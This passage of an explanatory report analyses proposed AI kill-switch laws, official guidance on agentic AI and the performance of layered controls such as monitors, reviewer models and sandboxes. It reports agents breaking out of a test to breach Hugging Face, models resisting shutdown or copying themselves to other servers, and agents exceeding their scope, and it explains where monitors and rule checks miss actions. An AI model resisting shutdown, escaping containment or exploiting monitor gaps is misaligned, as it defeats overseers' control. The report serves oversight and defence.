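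Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but it is unclear whether the bill would have applied to that incident. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in while taking a test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies, and the government could reply that the agents had left the test environment. The bill also concerns systems that companies make available to others, and OpenAI could point out that most of the activity came from a research model that it never offered to anyone.

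PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill as in committee. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass it this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it.

#### The Senate bill

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the US, but would let the company decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected, and a single objection blocks that procedure.

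The objection blocked only the fast route, and the bill could still go through the ordinary procedure. But Stanciuc (2026) had reported a day earlier, in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that Congress had no timetable for a vote on this or two other AI bills. The Senate bill lapses on 3 January if Congress has not passed it.

#### California's order and recommendations

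California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The order does not require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists several proposals, including a kill switch that an independent organisation would keep verifying.

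In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the reporting duty covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so developers might not have to report a break-in like the one in July.

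The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passes.

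Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news report, says the developer would be first responsible for containing a problem, and the state would step in only in exceptional cases where the developer cannot or will not. Developers and their cloud providers would prepare containment plans covering how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent bodies would regularly test these plans, including checking whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

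The report also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. The House bill would allow 15 days. If the deadline runs from discovery, shortening it would not help with incidents that go unnoticed for weeks, such as the one at the Australian government portal.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. None of this is law, and legislators can start proposing bills on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

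### Guidance from cyber agencies and Singapore

The bills are about companies that run frontier models. A business that runs one AI agent to handle refunds will find more practical advice in two voluntary texts.

The NSA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 30 April. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the NSA, CISA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January.

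| Topic | *Careful Adoption* | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Each agent has its own keys and the smallest role its task allows, and cannot change its own privileges | Each agent gets only the tools and data it needs, and an identity linked to someone accountable |
| Monitoring | Watch reasoning and tool calls as well as outputs, and use several independent monitors | Keep logs, set thresholds for alerts and go on testing after launch |
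| Reversibility | Classify actions by how reversible they are, and keep earlier versions to return to | Consider how reversible an agent's actions are before giving it the task |
| Intervention | Let people interrupt a running task, and require approval before high-impact actions | Require approval at checkpoints such as payments and deletions, and be able to take a faulty agent offline |

*Careful Adoption* illustrates its advice with invented incidents. In one, an agent that installs software updates can write to every file on the company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether this employee may give such an order. Among other safeguards, the guidance would give the agent no write access to logs and require a person's approval for any request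 to delete them.

In another example, a customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent and uses the old permissions to call account-management functions, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies therefore recommend that a central policy system decide whether to allow each action, as the shop's policy engine does.

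The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. This would rule out a refund agent that asks the manager for approval only when its confidence is low.

The advice on having agents approve one another's actions is weaker. It recommends approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when they are high. Agents that share a model may also share its blind spots, so three approvals could be little more reliable than one. The recommendations are also long lists in no order of priority. A small shop would do best to start by limiting the agent's privileges, because a payment key with narrow permissions limits the damage even if the monitor misses something.

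Singapore's framework gives more attention to whether human approval works in practice. It asks organisations to train reviewers to recognise automation bias and to audit their oversight over time. The shop's occasional test claims, which should fail, would be one way to audit that oversight.

Neither text creates new legal duties, but a shop that ignored well-known official advice might find it harder to argue in court that it had taken reasonable care. Singapore's framework also says organisations remain responsible for what their agents do.

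### The dispute over mandatory kill switches

Supporters argue that no law guarantees that an AI company can shut down its own model. Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face break-in and the Department of Commerce having to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The second case shows that the government can already stop some models, but export law was not written for this purpose. A dedicated law could set out the grounds for a shutdown order and how to appeal it.

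The break-in is a weaker argument for a mandatory switch, because OpenAI could already stop the agents in June but its responders let the run continue. Regular tests might have exposed the fault in the automatic stop that failed in September, so the independent testing California proposes may be more useful than the switch itself. The House bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop agents, but it does not explicitly require drills.

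Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is a political argument for such a capability and doesn't show whether it would work.

#### Disrupted services

Paul told the Senate that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the idea because another study could cause more delay.

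The House bill's thresholds address part of Paul's objection by excluding almost every business that merely uses AI. But a shutdown could still hurt those businesses. If the government stopped the model behind the refund agent, the shop's refunds would stop, and so would the work every other customer does with that model.

The bill sets out a graduated response. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. It would not have to adopt any of the milder measures. The shop should still have its own fallback, such as staff who can pay urgent refunds by hand, because a model provider can also fail without a government order.

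#### Unclear authority

IT Brew asks who gets to shut down AI embedded in business software, the vendor or the customer's head of IT. Supporters of the House bill can point out that it names one official for emergencies and leaves ordinary stops to companies. Kennedy's bill avoids the problem of government authority, but a company would have to switch off its own source of income, possibly during a dispute about whether anything was wrong.

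If both the House bill and California's proposal became law, a developer could face different federal and state tests for an emergency. The federal test would require a past incident, while California's officials would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious loss of control. California might therefore order a stop when the federal government declined to act.

#### Abuse of the switch

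An official could use a shutdown power to punish a company or favour its competitors. The House bill requires a report to Congress after each order and allows the company to appeal, but a petition to the Secretary does not suspend the order and counts as refused if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, but it may lose millions of dollars a day while it waits.

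The bill would also require companies to be able to suspend users whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk, including a risk of breaking the service's terms of use. In an emergency, the Secretary could order such suspensions. This power is useful against a user who is directing an attack, but it could also be used against a critic of the government. Orders must be proportionate, which gives a court grounds to intervene, but the bill allows only the company to appeal, not the suspended user.

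Supporters can reply that an order must have at least some immediate effect to be worth having, since an agent can do a great deal of harm during a court case. California's proposal is better balanced. An order would still take effect immediately, but officials would have to use the least restrictive measure, and a court could suspend the order while it considered the case.

#### Systems outside anyone's reach

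Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that models may resist being switched off, for example by copying themselves elsewhere, and that researchers have already caught models trying.

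A model's resistance to shutdown is more a reason to build the switch outside its reach, as OpenAI did with Control Room, than a reason not to have one. Copies on other people's computers are a harder problem. The House bill covers companies that run a model and offer it to others, so it apparently wouldn't cover a developer that only published its weights for download. California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

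Lieu replies that closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, are already carrying out unauthorised hacks. A developer could switch those models off. Rebholz wants companies to focus on controlling their own agents and to use ordinary cyber defences to keep out other people's.

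## How the controls perform together

The shop's policy engine, reviewer model, monitor and kill switch each let some improper refunds through. The number that get past all four depends on how the controls work together and whether they tend to fail at the same time.

### Monitoring and stopping as a chain

A monitor and a kill switch prevent harm only if three things happen in turn. The action has to reach the monitor, the monitor has to flag it, and a person or program has to stop the agent in time. The chance of preventing harm is therefore

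coverage × recall × chance of acting in time

With illustrative values of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.8, the result is about 0.61. Out of 100 harmful actions, 85 reach the monitor, the monitor flags about 77 of them, and staff stop about 61 in time. The other 39 cause harm, even though each step works at least 80% of the time.

In this example, the chain would prevent 67% of the harm if recall rose from 90% to 99%, and 72% if recall stayed at 90% but coverage were complete. With recall at 90% and coverage at 68%, the low end of the range implied by METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI, it would prevent only 49%.

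Each figure has to be measured on the cases that got through the previous step. If the shop measures its response time in drills with obvious alarms, for example, it will underestimate how long it takes to respond to ambiguous alerts.

The chance of acting in time also depends on how quickly the harm happens. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. With Control Room's 35 seconds added, an agent could run for about an hour without anyone missing a target.

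That would be fast enough to stop a repeat of the July attack, in which more than 30 hours passed between the replayed alert and the breach of Hugging Face, but far too slow to stop a single refund, which takes seconds. A check before the action avoids this problem because the refund isn't issued until the check returns a result.

### Why extra layers help less than they seem to

When any one of several checks can block an action, a harmful action gets through only if they all miss it. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

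But checks often fail for the same reason. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, and a standard way to model it uses a beta factor, β, for the share of failures that affect every check at once. If q is the miss rate of each check, two checks together miss

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If 30% of the misses have a common cause, the result is 0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 3.5%. More checks of the same kind barely reduce it:

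| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if 30% of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.00% |

These numbers are also illustrative. In this model, adding checks cannot bring the miss rate below 3%, but halving the common share to 15% would lower it to 2.2% with only two checks.

The shop could easily create common causes of failure by accident. Its agent, reviewer and monitor may run on the same model and share its blind spots. If one administrator login controls both the policy engine and the monitor, anyone who steals it can switch off both. And if both controls read their list of tools from one configuration file, a new payment tool missing from that file will bypass both.

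Layers can also all miss the same attack because nobody has built a defence against it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts defences by the part of the agent system they protect and the timing of the attack. It finds no defence for 7 of the 28 combinations. The count is based on each defence's claimed coverage, so the real gaps may be larger.

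### A test of stacked checks

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks miss the same actions. The test used 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The checks were four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns.

| Pair of checks | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
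|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of the two Claude models missed a harmful action, the other missed it about half the time. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a common share of about 46%, which is worse than the 30% in the example above.

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers:

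n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the measured joint miss rate, and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two Claude models, n is about 1.3, so the second model added about a third of an independent layer. When a request for human review also counts as a miss, all four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 independent layers. The rules combined with a single judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09 layers.

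Using reviewers from different companies may not help much either. Under the stricter count, pairs that included a DeepSeek model were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge. Yang estimates that this difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method, so it is unclear how much comes from similarities between the models.

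A check's accuracy when tested alone is also a poor guide to what it adds to other controls. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter count, but it caught nothing that the judges had missed. A company choosing a new control should therefore test it on the harmful actions that its existing controls miss.

The results depend heavily on how well the rules suit the agent's work. The project that built the rules also wrote two of the three sets of examples, and the rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of those two. In the third set, which covers subjects such as cloud logins and databases, they missed 52.9%, which is too many for the check to offer much protection, even if it is independent.

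Yang's examples were also fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, and might then have to fool only the judge.

Yang found that one judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if every request it made for human review counted as a catch, and 9.8% if none did. Which figure applies at the shop depends on whether the manager reads the requests or approves them by reflex.

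Yang did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent can complete under the combined checks. The loss of completed tasks can outweigh the benefit, as it did for some models when Peters-Gill and colleagues replaced CaMeL with multi-CaMeL.

### OpenAI's layers from research to release

OpenAI described how it combines its own controls on 18 November 2026. Its account covers sandboxing, monitoring, alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and system-level controls. This is a wider scheme than the four layers inside its monitoring system. The company relies on different protections as a model moves from research to public release:

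| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on more |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, Slack, internal code and infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever outside users and organisations connect it to | Alignment and system-level controls |

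A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The order makes sense, because a model in training may not yet behave reliably, while a released model has to reach real systems to be useful. But it means OpenAI relies more on alignment just as mistakes become more harmful to other people.

Alignment is also hard to express as a miss rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every situation, so the company relies on proxies, such as fixed tests and observations of real use. In one study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, but models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The tests can help OpenAI choose between models, but they do not give a failure rate that could be used in the formulas above.

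The protections are not fully independent. If training taught a model to hide bad intentions, the model would be less aligned and its monitor would be less likely to notice those intentions.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* shows how one control can make up for a loose limit in another. By default, the coding agent can read most files on a user's computer, some of which may contain passwords or keys, because programming tools need files from many places. The sandbox also blocks network access, so a command that reads a key cannot upload it. If the user opens the network to download software, the same read access becomes much riskier.

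An agent in the sandbox could still make a malicious change to a file it is allowed to edit, and another program might later run that file outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on training and alignment to prevent this. For agents that run persistently, such as OpenClaw, OpenAI combines the sandbox with Auto-review, separate agent identities, activity records and trusted services that manage the agent.

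The shop gets the model at the last stage, after OpenAI has lifted the strict isolation it uses in research. OpenAI does not know what a refund agent should be allowed to do, so the shop has to add its own narrow limits, such as the refund-only key.

### How many organisations have these controls

Companies may not use effective controls even when they are available. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It calls for organisational changes so that companies adopt such methods, and for research into controls for more capable agents.

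Three surveys from 2026 give an idea of how common the controls are. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports one by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), and ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports one by Salt Labs. Security vendors paid for or produced both surveys. The consultancy Bain ran the third.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
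| EMA for Cequence Security (vendor survey) | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations deploying or evaluating agents | 34.2% check authorisation when an agent tries to act |
| Salt Labs, part of Salt Security (vendor survey) | More than 380 security and technology professionals | 17.5% can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly |
| Bain (consultancy survey) | 951 respondents | 38% require human approval, and 7% run fully autonomous agents in production |

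In the EMA survey, another 37.6% of organisations check authorisation through periodic policy reviews, and 21.3% rely on standing permissions. Neither method would hold the $340 refund for a manager's approval. Some of these organisations were only evaluating agents and may not have needed runtime checks yet, so the survey may understate how many companies with live agents use them.

The same survey found that 48.5% of organisations were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set up agents with least-privilege access. At least 15.8% were therefore very confident without having taken the basic step that would justify it.

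The EMA report also found that 65% of organisations said agents had acted outside their intended scope, and it attributes this to excessive permissions. A survey taken at one point in time cannot establish that permissions were the cause, because companies that use agents heavily might have both more permissions to manage and more incidents.

Salt Labs found that only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace an agent's path from the first instruction to the outcome. More than 60% thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what an agent had done the day before. These organisations would struggle to decide whether an alert was real while the agent was still running.

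Bain's results suggest that people still provide much of the control. Besides the 38% that require approval, 32% use guardrails with exceptions, where a person steps in when the agent cannot handle something confidently. The survey does not show how carefully those people review requests.

A larger survey measures opinion more than practice. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the views of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. The 87% may include companies with good controls that want better ones, as well as companies with none.

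All these figures come from people describing their own organisations. Respondents may not know about agents that other departments have set up. Vendors also have an interest in publishing results that make their products seem necessary. The surveys support the broad conclusion that many organisations lack automatic controls, but small differences between their percentages mean little.

### What the controls cost

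The costs take different forms, and most of the available figures come from the people who built the controls:

| Control | Measured or estimated cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rules checked before an action (AgentSpec) | A few milliseconds per check, and 4.4 percentage points fewer safe robot tasks completed | Its developers |
| Reviewer model (Caper) | 3.2 seconds per decision and $0.019 per task | Its developers |
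| Human approval of actions outside the Codex sandbox | 720 interruptions in 10,000 actions | OpenAI |
| Continuous monitoring | About 20% more computing for the monitored models | OpenAI |
| Emergency halt to training | 11 days | OpenAI |

The last row comes from the September incident. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models afterward. The company had already paused some training for two weeks in August, and Help Net Security reports that many jobs then had to wait until staff could move them to more secure environments.

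For the shop, delay and computing matter less than staff time. Every extra check that can flag a refund adds false alarms. Two independent checks, each with a 5% false positive rate, flag 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of proper refunds, so the manager would receive about 96 false alarms a month from the shop's 980 proper refunds, up from 49 with one check.

The shop could instead hold a refund only when both checks flag it, which would cut the manager's false alarms to two or three a month. But if each check independently catches 90% of improper refunds, both would flag only 81% of them. A better compromise might be to hold large refunds when either check flags them and small ones only when both do.

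Controls that interrupt people too often can also cause them to switch off other protections. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users move from Codex's default mode to Full Access mode, where the environment enforces no rules. They switch to get fewer prompts, but they also lose the sandbox. Auto-review gives users less reason to switch.

A stricter control can be less effective overall if it drives more users to bypass it. Suppose one control catches 95% of harmful actions but annoys a fifth of users into turning it off. If those users' agents are as risky as everyone else's, it catches 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of all harmful actions. A milder control that catches 85% and loses only 5% of users would catch about 81%. A company comparing the two would need to count both how many people bypass each control and how many harmful actions it stops in tests.
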